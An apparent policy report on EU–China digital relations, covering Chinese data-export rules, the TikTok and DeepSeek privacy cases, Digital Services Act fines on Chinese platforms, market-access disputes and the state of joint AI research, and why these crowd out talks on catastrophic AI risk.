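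Cancelling a dialogue is a convenient way to apply pressure. A government needs no new law to do it, can reverse the decision within weeks and doesn't have to give a reason. It will choose a meeting it can do without. China had good reason to keep the trade talks because it wanted to head off European tariffs. It could expect the digital dialogue to repeat the complaints about data and market access it had heard in 2023. A European official hoping to ask Zhang how Chinese companies test their models for biological risks would have lost the chance partly because of a dispute over solar inverters.

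Linkage can also help two sides reach a deal, because each can give way on the subject it cares less about. In October the EU obtained limits on hybrid cars and concessions on rare earths and market access, according to The Irish Times' *EU and China strike deal to curb car exports and avert trade war* (2026). China made this deal six days before the next scheduled meeting of EU leaders, whereas just before such a meeting in June it had withdrawn something. AI safety was not part of the October deal, and there is no sign that either side asked for it.

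Trade tension can explain only part of the gap. The digital dialogue had already gone more than two and a half years without a meeting when China cancelled the June round, while ministers still met on water and the environment. Two months after the October deal eased the tension, the two sides still had no new date. The simplest explanation is that neither side wanted the meeting very much.

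## Why do data flows take up so much of the digital talks?

Data flows take up so much of the talks because China's rules on exporting data interfere with the daily work of many European companies, and because officials can ease those rules one industry at a time. The EU also restricts what data Chinese companies may send to China, so both sides have complaints. Data flows have had their own standing channel since August 2024, while AI has none. But even a complete agreement on data would do little about catastrophic risk, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on where companies store their records.

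When the channel opened, the EU said much of the investment between the two economies depended on companies' ability to manage data across borders. It named finance and insurance, pharmaceuticals, cars, and information technology as the sectors most affected, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald.

### How China controls data exports

Kommerskollegium's *Economic Security and Digital Trade* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, describes how China has built up its data rules law by law. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must keep personal information and "important data" in China unless they pass a security assessment. The Data Security Law of 2021 extended state supervision to almost all data, including readings from factory machines. It requires the authorities to classify data by its relevance to national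 security, the economy and the public interest.

The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about identifiable people and borrows from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that sends such information abroad usually needs each person's separate consent. It must also pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, obtain a certificate from an approved body, or sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient.

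The category of "important data" causes the most trouble. It roughly means data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked, but the law gives no clear criteria. Kommerskollegium, citing the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, reports that foreign companies therefore tend to keep all their data in China to be safe. In the chamber's 2025 business confidence survey, 73% of respondents said that doing business in China had become harder over the past year. Their answers reflect weak demand and price wars as well as data rules, so the figure is a better measure of the general mood than of any one law's effect.

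In September 2022 China began requiring many ordinary companies to undergo security assessments. A company needed one if it had exported personal information on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. Below that level, it still had to sign and file a contract or get a certificate, even to export a short list of employees.

The Cyberspace Administration relaxed its rules on data exports in March 2024. It raised the main threshold to one million people, counted over a calendar year, and exempted small exports altogether. It also exempted data that a company needs to manage its staff or carry out a customer's contract, such as a hotel booking. Companies no longer had to apply for an assessment of "important data" unless the authorities had told them or publicly announced that their data was important.

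The resulting thresholds also apply to carmakers, as set out in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, a translation with commentary.

| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
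| Personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these |

The 2024 rules helped an insurer with 200,000 customers more than a manufacturer whose machines might produce important data. They also let free-trade zones publish "negative lists" of data that still needs approval, so that companies registered there can export the rest. Kommerskollegium found that only a few zones had published lists, some of which covered a single industry.

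### A carmaker's test data

Suppose a Swedish carmaker drives forty test cars around Hefei for six weeks to improve its driver-assistance software. The cars record pedal and steering movements, their position, camera images and radar data. The company's engineers in Gothenburg want the recordings sent to them. China's industry ministry and seven other Chinese bodies published guidelines for such transfers on 3 February 2026.

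The carmaker first has to decide whether it is exporting data. Remote access from abroad counts as an export, so the rules apply even if the recordings stay on a server in Hefei and the engineers log in from Sweden.

Next, the company must work out whether the recordings contain important data. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* that the guidelines list 27 categories and 51 types. Huld points out in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that the list is a set of tests rather than a fixed catalogue. Pedal and steering records used to train driver-assistance software can become important data once the company combines them with outside images and radar. This happens if, for example, the combination could reveal a military zone or a government office at county level or above, or if it reflects economic activity, such as traffic or pedestrian flows, across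 a prefecture-level city for 30 days or more.

Most of the uncertainty is in this step. The carmaker has to judge both what the recordings show and what someone could infer by analysing them. Hefei is a provincial capital full of government offices, so the cars would have filmed some. Six weeks is longer than 30 days, but it is debatable whether forty cars can reflect the economic activity of a whole city. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to assume the data is important.

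The images and coordinates may also count as mapping data, which needs a separate approval or map review before the company can apply for the security assessment. The cameras film passers-by and number plates, and the company has to estimate how many different people it could identify. It could blur the faces, but that would make the recordings less useful for teaching software to notice where a pedestrian is looking.

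If the company goes ahead, its Chinese subsidiary carries out a self-assessment and applies to the Cyberspace Administration. It may not split the data into small batches to stay under a threshold. After approval, it must keep a full copy of the outgoing network traffic for a week and its logs for at least three years, and apply again if a change in circumstances affects the data's security.

The carmaker could instead send only the pedal and steering records, without the images. These records would probably not be important data, but they would show that a driver braked without showing why. It could also hire engineers in Hefei to analyse the data there. Many companies do something like this, and Kommerskollegium counts the duplicate staff and computer systems among the main costs of the Chinese rules.

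Specialists disagree about how much the guidelines help. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun write that the older rules for cars defined important data so broadly that companies could not legally export some low-risk data they had good reason to send. Geopolitechs calls the new guidelines "generally good news" for European carmakers. Huld finds little in them that is fundamentally new and expects closer scrutiny of the industry. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the guidelines took effect on 1 July 2026 and make transfers more workable but tighten expectations about important data.

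In May 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government published a detailed list of the car data that still needs approval, including remote-control commands and supply-chain records. But the list also covers any other data that the responsible authorities recognise as important, so companies cannot tell from it exactly which data needs approval.

### The Cross-Border Data Flow Communication Mechanism

The EU and China opened a channel for such complaints on 27 August 2024. It is meant to find ways to help European businesses transfer non-personal data and comply with Chinese data laws, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 28 / 08 / 2024* (2024). China's Cyberspace Administration described it more loosely, as an exchange of policies and practices.

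Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, and Sabine Weyand, head of the Commission's trade department, co-chaired the first meeting by video. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese readout, concluded that the meeting had produced no concrete results. The EU sent a trade official and China sent a regulator whose job includes national security, which suggests that the two sides see the subject differently.

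They met again in Brussels on 17 July 2025, a week before the leaders' summit. Officials from China's industry and commerce ministries and the Commission's justice and digital departments took part, according to SESEC's *EU-China Dialogue on Cross-Border Data Flow in Brussels*, which relies on the Chinese readout. The two sides agreed to set up a working group on car data. The readout also reports "broad consensus" on reciprocity, but the EU still complained about unclear Chinese data rules at the summit a week later.

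By February 2026 the mechanism had met only twice. Geopolitechs considered the working group the mechanism's most concrete outcome. Kommerskollegium found no measurable improvement for companies.

The guidelines on car data may be another result, since China published them less than seven months after agreeing to the working group. Geopolitechs interprets them as a Chinese effort to move the talks forward. But an official explanation in China Electronics News (2026) gives three reasons for the guidelines: Communist Party policy on data flows, convenience for the industry, and an international data initiative that Xi Jinping announced in 2024. It does not list the talks with the EU. China might well have written similar rules anyway, because its own carmakers also need to move data abroad.

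Industry groups have also started work on data flows. In March 2026 the Chinese carmakers' association and the Beijing office of its European counterpart signed a memorandum on the subject, according to SMM's *CAAM and European Auto Makers Sign MoU on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2026). In July a Chinese–German working group on connected cars began a joint study of data flows, according to the Internet Info Agency's *China-Germany Smart Connected Vehicle Standards Working Group Holds First 2026 Meeting* (2026).

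The channel's main limitation is that it covers only non-personal data. Officials have discussed aggregated results of clinical trials and the operation of charging stations, but the EU and China have no formal channel for negotiating about personal data. The existing channel would therefore not cover the faces in the carmaker's recordings, even though they are in the same files as the radar data.

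Chinese companies have a similar problem in Europe. Geopolitechs gives the example of battery performance data linked to a vehicle's identification number. This can count as personal data under the GDPR, so a manufacturer cannot send it to its researchers in China without taking the required legal steps. European rules on purely industrial data are looser, which worries MERICS. It notes that the mechanism seems designed mainly to help European companies take data out of China, while the EU has no comprehensive rules for non-personal vehicle data sent to China.

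### European privacy law and the TikTok case

The GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the EU if the data stays well protected. The simplest route is an "adequacy decision", in which the Commission recognises another country's protection as essentially equivalent to the EU's. Kommerskollegium considers such a decision for China unrealistic. Without one, companies mostly rely on standard contracts, but a contract between two companies does not bind the Chinese state. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, even without a court order.

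TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, became the test case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises it for the whole EU because its European headquarters is in Dublin. In May 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for transferring user data to China and €45 million was for not properly telling users about the transfers, according to PPC Land. It also gave TikTok six months to comply with the law or suspend the transfers.

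The transfers consisted of employees in China remotely accessing European users' data. The Irish regulator thus treated remote access as an export, just as the Chinese guidelines do for a carmaker's engineers in Gothenburg.

The regulator found that TikTok had failed to show that the data was as well protected as in the EU, but it did not find that Chinese officials had read anyone's data. TikTok replied that the Chinese authorities had never asked for European users' data and that it had never provided any (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, Reuters).

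TikTok appealed and asked the court to suspend the ban in the meantime, arguing that compliance would cost billions of euros that it could not recover if it won. The regulator answered that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at stake, according to the High Court's *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025). The court granted the suspension in November 2025, and Ireland's Supreme Court confirmed in April 2026 that the transfers could continue during the appeal, RTÉ reported.

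On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, explains that the regulator did not have to do its own study of Chinese law and only needed to find a gap in TikTok's assessment. This puts a heavy burden on any company with staff in China, because it has to prove that a foreign state's powers do not undermine its safeguards.

But the court also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had failed to explain why the company's new privacy measures made no difference to the penalty. The court therefore cancelled the order on transfers and told the regulator to reconsider. TikTok can keep sending data to China until the regulator makes a new decision, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

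The court gave a further judgment on the size of the fine on 30 June. Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the EU's Court of Justice would give guidance before the Irish court decided. Payment may be a long way off, since Irish privacy fines become payable only after a court confirms them. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on various companies and received barely €20 million.

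TikTok faces a second inquiry. In April 2025 it admitted that some European data had been stored on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence. The regulator opened the new case that July and inspected TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

### The measures against DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's chatbot raised the same problem more directly, because its privacy policy said the company stored users' data in China. In January 2025, days after the app became popular in Europe, Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected and why. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator found this answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

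DeepSeek had no European headquarters, so no single regulator took the lead, and national authorities could act on their own. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She said DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to the European standard. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove the app from their German stores.

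In both measures, the regulators asked where people's questions went and who could read them, not what the model could do. A chatbot that stored every conversation in Frankfurt would have passed this test even if it gave detailed advice on growing a virus.

### Where data policy meets AI policy

Data and AI policy overlap most clearly in training data. The carmaker's recordings are valuable because developers can use them to train driving software. China treats such data as a strategic resource, and the EU adopted a strategy in 2025 to make more data available for AI development. Privacy law limits which data developers may use. McCann FitzGerald reports that the Irish regulator pressed Meta and LinkedIn to improve safeguards when they trained models on Europeans' data, and opened an inquiry into X over its Grok models. All three companies are American, so this part of the dispute would exist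 without China.

The other overlap is the Chinese state's access to data. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and unpublished work, so a record of their conversations could be more revealing than a list of the videos they watched. Europeans worry about espionage and influence campaigns, and they have similar fears about connected cars. These security concerns are serious, but they differ from the danger that a model helps a terrorist or escapes human control.

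DeepSeek illustrates the difference because it also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A European university can download them and run the model on its own computers without sending anything to China, which solves the privacy problem. But if the model could help someone plan a cyberattack, it could still do so on the university's computers, and anyone else could download it too.

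An agreement on data could help with catastrophic risk by exempting warnings about dangerous AI models from China's security assessments for data exports. Suppose a Chinese developer found that its new model could help design a pathogen, and wanted to send the test results to the EU's AI Office. Chinese officials might well classify those results as important data, and the developer would then need a security assessment before it could warn anyone in Europe. The guidelines for cars already contain a similar exemption, for data that a company needs to send abroad to fix a security flaw, provided it has reported the flaw to the industry ministry. Even with an exemption for AI warnings, the EU and China would have to decide which dangers to test for and what a developer should do about a bad result.

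The data mechanism brings together some of the officials who could discuss AI. The Cyberspace Administration regulates Chinese chatbots, and the Commission's digital department, which attended the Brussels meeting, includes the AI Office. On 16 July 2025, the day before that meeting, Wang Jingtao met a state secretary at Germany's digital ministry in Berlin. They discussed data flows and AI governance and agreed to expand exchanges on AI governance, according to GMT8 Press' *Deputy Director Wang Jingtao of the Cyberspace Administration of China held talks* (2025). The Chinese account of his Brussels meeting mentions only data.

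## How do platform rules and market access shape the digital talks?

Both the EU and China use the digital talks to defend their own companies in disputes that are not about catastrophic AI risk, which leaves less time for AI. By early December 2026 the Commission had fined two Chinese shopping platforms, AliExpress and Temu, a total of €750 million and had open cases against TikTok and Shein. It had also proposed laws that could remove the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE from European telecoms networks and give European bidders an advantage in public contracts. China calls these proposals protectionist, while the EU complains that its companies have much less access to the Chinese market than Chinese companies have to the EU market.

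### How the Digital Services Act works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates each of these services and supervises them directly. The first 19, listed in the Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), included AliExpress and TikTok alongside Amazon, Facebook, Wikipedia and the German fashion shop Zalando. The Commission added Shein in April 2024 and Temu a month later.

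The first group of platforms had to comply from the end of August 2023, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. AliExpress and TikTok had therefore been under the new rules for about three weeks when Věra Jourová explained them to Zhang Guoqing in Beijing.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a designated platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year and take measures to reduce them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. These risks include the spread of illegal products and harm to elections, public health or children. The AI Act uses the same phrase for the dangers of very capable models, but the DSA is about what people see and buy on a platform.

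The Commission usually starts a case by asking a company for information. It can then open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. The case can end with binding commitments from the company or with a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A company fined for failing to assess or reduce its risks must submit a plan to correct the failure. A board of national regulators has one month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide. If the company doesn't carry out the plan, the Commission can impose further penalties that grow until it does.

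### AliExpress, Temu, TikTok and Shein

| Platform | Main allegations | Stage in early December 2026 | Fine or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | Failed to assess and limit the sale of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods | Fined in July 2026; action plan was due on 20 October | €550 million; commitments in June 2025 |
| Temu | Failed to assess the risk of illegal goods; weak controls on them | Fined in May 2026; action plan accepted in October; new preliminary findings in November | €200 million; separate consumer-law commitments in November 2026 |
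| TikTok | Addictive design, poor protection of minors, harmful "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 | No DSA fine; commitments in 2024 and 2025 |
| Shein | Illegal goods, addictive design, unclear recommendations | Under investigation since February 2026 | None |

The AliExpress fine is the largest under the DSA so far. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the company did not properly assess the risk of illegal products or take effective measures against it. According to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, AliExpress overstated how well its systems detected and removed such products and gave too little thought to whether its recommendations and advertising made them more visible. Investigators found unsafe toys and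 possibly dangerous cosmetics still on sale after being reported.

AliExpress had already made binding commitments in June 2025 on recommendations, advertising and the tracing of sellers. These settled some of the case, but not the part that led to the fine. The company called the fine "disproportionate" and said the Commission had overlooked its recent improvements, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026). It plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). If AliExpress submitted its action plan on time, the Commission has until about 20 December to rule on it.

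The first Temu case was about the company's risk assessment for 2024. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) objects that Temu relied on general information about online shopping, not evidence about its own site. The Commission had paid an independent organisation to buy and test products from Temu. According to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026), a very high share of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety standards. Temu replied that the decision didn't reflect its current systems.

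On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. Temu promised to analyse the risks on its platform and check whether its recommendations help illegal goods to spread, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Three weeks later the Commission issued new preliminary findings, this time on what Temu does about the risks. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it receives, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). These findings could lead to a second fine. Temu also made promises to national consumer authorities on 26 November. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026)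 lists an end to fake discounts, false warnings that an item is nearly sold out, and "spin the wheel" games that shoppers had to play before entering the site.

The EU's cases against TikTok are mainly about its effect on users. In August 2024 TikTok promised to withdraw a scheme that rewarded Europeans for watching videos, and in December 2025 it made commitments on advertising transparency. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that features such as endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached its reported 2025 revenue target of $186 billion.

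Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. In November the Commission turned to how TikTok recommends more and more of what a user has already watched, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk this posed, according to the preliminary findings summarised by Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

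The case against Shein is the newest. The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names three concerns: illegal products, including child-like sex dolls; points and rewards that may be addictive; and a lack of clarity about how Shein chooses what to recommend. The Commission had published no findings by early November.

### Does the Commission single out Chinese platforms?

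The DSA applies to any large service, wherever its owner is based. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and in October 2026 it opened proceedings against Booking.com, which is based in the Netherlands.

But the outcomes so far have fallen more heavily on Chinese companies. According to the European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, all four Chinese services have faced formal proceedings, compared with 8 of the 24 others still under supervision. Chinese companies account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines. Amazon is the most awkward comparison for Brussels, because it also lets outside traders sell to Europeans but has received only requests for information.

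These figures don't prove discrimination, because the platforms differ in what they sell and how closely they check their sellers, and the Commission had test results to support its case against Temu. To find out whether the Commission treated similar cases alike, someone would have to buy the same kinds of chargers and toys from Amazon and compare the failure rates. In their public replies, the companies have mostly disputed the size of the fines or the facts, and have not argued that the Commission targeted them for being Chinese.

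China's government also seems to care more about other EU laws than about the DSA. In September 2026, two months after the AliExpress fine, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong listed the EU measures that troubled Beijing most that year, according to *China-EU trade talks signal need to manage differences* (Yin, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. He named three bills on cybersecurity, industry and public procurement, but not the DSA.

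### The 2023 action plan on product safety

The EU and China signed one agreement on online shopping, the action plan that both sides welcomed at the September 2023 digital dialogue. The Commission and China's customs administration agreed to exchange information quickly about unsafe products sold online, hold regular workshops on laws and good practice, and train companies in EU safety rules, according to the Commission text reproduced by CDE Almería.

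If a laboratory in Spain finds that a phone charger overheats and can start a fire, the Commission can send the model number, the seller's name and the test report to the Chinese customs administration, which can look for the exporter and stop further shipments. Both sides can repeat the test, and nobody has to reveal a secret. China has a reason to help because dangerous chargers damage the reputation of its other exporters.

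AI risk had none of these advantages in 2023. The EU and China had no shared test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the EU had not finished its own rules. No office on either side had a clear mandate to send or receive a warning about a model. A useful warning might also have revealed how the developer built the model or what an intelligence agency knew about it. Customs officers can't stop someone from downloading a model whose weights are public the way they can stop a shipment of chargers at a port.

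European and Chinese officials had also been exchanging warnings about dangerous goods since 2006, so the action plan extended existing product safety work to online sales. A first agreement on AI testing would have required new contacts and methods.

The action plan did not solve the problem. In May 2026 the Commission still concluded that European shoppers were "very likely to encounter illegal items on Temu". The EU now relies more on measures it can take alone, such as DSA fines and the €3 customs charge it introduced in July 2026 on parcels worth less than €150. The plan may still have kept some unsafe products off the market, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. Its signatories promised to share information and train sellers, and neither promise requires a platform to remove anything. A similar AI agreement could help officials learn about a dangerous model without giving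 them any power over its developer.

### What the EU wants from China

When EU officials ask for "reciprocity", they mean that European companies should have the kind of access to China's market that Chinese companies have to Europe's. Their complaint about unequal access covers four main areas besides data.

China has long capped foreign ownership in cloud computing, so in most of the country a European provider needs a Chinese partner that holds the licence. By contrast, Alibaba can run its own data centres in Germany. Since 2024, China has allowed full foreign ownership of some cloud services in pilot areas, including parts of Beijing and Shanghai, but companies that want to serve customers nationwide still face limits.

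Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia have lost most of their small share of China's telecom network market. Chinese operators buy mainly from Huawei and ZTE, and foreign equipment can face a security review. European officials see this as the same policy that China objects to in Europe.

China also keeps much of its public procurement for domestic suppliers. It applied to join the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement in 2007 but has never completed the negotiations, so it has no general duty to let European companies bid. Since January 2026, Chinese-made products have had a 20% price advantage in government tenders. If a Chinese server costs 110 yuan and a foreign one costs 100, the buyer counts the Chinese price as 88 when comparing them.

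The dispute over standards is less visible. European companies want an equal say in the Chinese committees that write technical specifications, and they want China to use international standards where they exist. A manufacturer that must meet a separate Chinese standard may have to design and test its product twice.

China can reply that it has opened parts of its telecoms and cloud markets while the EU has been closing parts of its own. It also points out that its trade with the EU continues to grow. That trade reached $608 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 12.4% on the year before, according to Chinese customs figures quoted by Yin. The EU answers that much of this growth is in Chinese exports. According to Ng, China's surplus with the EU rose by 15% in 2025 and by another 10% in the first four months of 2026.

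### Huawei, ZTE and three proposed laws

In January 2020 the EU agreed recommendations on 5G security, which advised member states to restrict "high-risk" suppliers in sensitive parts of their networks. The recommendations are voluntary because national security is a matter for each country. In June 2023 the Commission concluded that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers, but by then only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. Sweden had banned both companies from its 5G networks. Germany waited until 2024, when its operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from the core of their networks by the end of 2026.

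The Commission now wants binding rules. In January 2026 it proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and it later proposed two other bills that China objects to.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Make mobile operators remove key equipment made by suppliers that the EU lists as high-risk, and allow similar limits in other critical sectors | Proposed in January 2026 |
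| Industrial Accelerator Act | Favour European-made products in some public spending and attach conditions to some large foreign investments | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Public Procurement Act | Let public bodies favour European companies in services such as energy, railways and ports, and make them consider security when they compare bids | Proposed by September 2026 |

All three bills were still proposals in September 2026, when He Yadong asked the EU to revise their "discriminatory provisions". The European Parliament and the member states in the Council can change each bill before agreeing on a final text, which gives Beijing a reason to keep lobbying. Member states disagree about how firm to be with China. Ng notes that Germany has traditionally preferred dialogue and opposed the 2024 tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, but that its car and chemical companies now face severe pressure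 from Chinese competitors.

Under the Cybersecurity Act proposal, the Commission would first identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity concern and then suppliers under their control. The proposal doesn't name Huawei or China, but Huawei objected that the EU would be excluding companies based on their country of origin rather than technical evidence. The objection is partly reasonable, since no EU government has published proof of a deliberate back door in Huawei's 5G equipment.

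European officials answer that no inspection could prove the equipment safe. A supplier can change it later through a software update, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. These officials locate the danger in the supplier's legal position and Europe's dependence on it, so passing a test today would offer little reassurance in a crisis. The argument is plausible, but it leaves a Chinese supplier with no way to show that it is not a threat.

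The Industrial Accelerator Act is easier for Beijing to attack. It would set conditions on large investments in areas such as batteries from countries that dominate world production. An investor might have to take a European partner, license its technology or hire mainly EU workers. The EU spent years objecting to similar conditions in China, and the leaders opposed forced technology transfers in their 2019 statement. Supporters can call the bill reciprocity, but that is different from applying neutral rules.

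He accused the EU of protectionism "under the pretexts of cybersecurity and industrial development". That charge is weakest against the DSA, whose duties depend on the number of users, and stronger against the three bills, which treat companies differently based on where they or their products come from. But China is poorly placed to object in principle, because it has used ownership limits, security reviews and domestic preferences for much longer.

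### Do these disputes affect AI?

Some of these rules could also apply to AI. If the Public Procurement Act passes, a European port buying software to plan container movements would have to consider security when comparing bids. A bidder whose software ran on a Chinese model might lose marks, even if the port ran the model on its own computers. Czechia went further in July 2025 and banned DeepSeek's products from its state administration, on the advice of its cybersecurity agency.

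Market access for AI is just as uneven. Europeans can use a Chinese chatbot unless a regulator intervenes, whereas France's Mistral would need to satisfy China's rules on algorithms and political content before offering its chatbot to the Chinese public. The EU's December 2023 request for a level playing field in AI partly concerned this imbalance.

Limits on public purchases, like the privacy measures against DeepSeek's app, would do little about catastrophic risk. The port's security check would cover who controls the supplier and whether the software could send data abroad or be switched off, but probably not whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen.

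The Digital Services Act (DSA) may bear more directly on AI risk. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with an average of 159 million monthly users in the EU. In January it had opened an investigation that included Grok, X's built-in chatbot. DeepSeek's chatbot could face the same duties as ChatGPT if it had enough European users and a comparable search function. Its owner would then have to assess risks to public health and public security, and the Commission could ask to see the results.

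The shopping cases suggest how such an assessment could go wrong. Temu described the risks of online shopping in general, and AliExpress overestimated its own controls. Jahangir notes that the board of national regulators found that outsiders regularly identified risks that platforms' assessments had missed. Under the AI Act, the makers of the most capable models also assess the dangers themselves first. A Chinese or American developer could make the same mistakes when assessing whether a model might help with a cyberattack. Officials from both sides could use the DSA cases to decide how much independent testing to require, though neither side has proposed this at the digital dialogue.

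### The same officials and the same meetings

Many of the people who deal with AI in the Commission also deal with platforms and telecoms. The digital department, DG CONNECT, enforces the DSA, drafted the Cybersecurity Act revision and includes the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen is responsible for all of these subjects. She presented the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026 (photograph in Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) and announced the AliExpress fine on 20 July.

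If Virkkunen met Zhang, she would be asking for help with AI risk while also being responsible for fining Chinese companies and possibly excluding Huawei. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a request for information about a Chinese model would lead to a penalty or a ban, because the Commission can use what it learns about a platform in a DSA case. A promise not to use safety information for other purposes might help, but the Commission is legally required to enforce its rules and could not promise to ignore a serious breach.

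On the Chinese side, the subjects overlap most at the industry ministry, which handles telecoms equipment, cloud licences and AI policy. The commerce ministry leads the complaints about European laws, and the customs administration is responsible for the action plan on unsafe products. Because these subjects share one agenda, each has its own reason to ask Zhang for time.

In 2023, AI was one of about ten topics at a single meeting. A minister who has to report back to companies will probably spend more time on a fine or a blocked contract than on a danger no company has asked about. Since June 2026, the Trade and Investment Consultations have taken over some market-access complaints. That could leave more time for AI at a third digital dialogue, but it also gives both governments one less reason to hold it.

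## What is left of EU–China research cooperation on AI?

The EU and China still run joint research programmes on food and the environment, but not on AI. Under the rules for 2026 and 2027, organisations in China cannot join AI projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, including its project on making frontier models safe. Scientists have kept closer ties than their governments. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers in Europe and China wrote almost 37,000 AI papers together, nearly half of them with British partners.

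### The 1998 agreement and the unfinished roadmap

The EU and China signed an agreement on scientific and technological cooperation in 1998. It is still in force because they "tacitly renewed" it in 2024, according to the EU Delegation to China. A tacit renewal needs no new text, so neither side had to say whether the agreement should cover AI.

A joint steering committee oversees the agreement. It held its 17th meeting in Beijing on 13 October 2026. Officials discussed each side's research plans, the movement of researchers, research values and the two remaining joint programmes. The delegation's summary of the meeting does not mention AI.

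In 2019 the two sides also began work on a joint roadmap meant to set fair conditions for cooperation in science and innovation. Friends of Europe's *The evolving dynamics of research and innovation engagement* treats the roadmap as one of the first steps in the EU's move towards demanding reciprocity as well as openness in research.

In 2021 Maria Cristina Russo, the Commission's top official for international research cooperation, said that EU demands for fairness in innovation and scientific integrity were holding up the talks (Research Professional News, 2021). The Commission meanwhile removed details of the disagreements from its online statement about the talks.

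By late 2024 the EU and China had an "agreement on paper" about research, including open science, ethics, mobility and gender equality, according to Science|Business' *EU and China remain stalled on science and innovation roadmap* (2024). They still disagreed on innovation, which covered intellectual property, standards, product approval and access to government contracts. None of these disputes was about dangerous AI. The Commission wanted a deal on every part of the roadmap, so the agreed rules on research ethics had to wait for a compromise on public procurement.

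### The food and climate programmes

Under Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, Chinese organisations took part in EU projects more than 600 times, in over 280 grant agreements, according to the EU delegation. These figures cover all subjects, and a single university can appear many times. The delegation gives no comparable total for Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021.

Many of the Chinese participants were funded through a co-funding mechanism that the two sides agreed in 2015. Chinese ministries and a Chinese science foundation paid for the Chinese side of joint projects, and the two sides chose five flagship subjects. Only two flagships remain, one on food, agriculture and "biosolutions" (such as microbes that replace chemical pesticides) and the other on climate change and biodiversity.

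CGTN (2025) dates an earlier renewal of the funding to April 2022. According to Dang (2026), in *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*, Chinese media reported a further agreement in July 2026, for 2025 to 2027. This second renewal came a month after China cancelled the digital dialogue, so a trade dispute did not stop all joint work.

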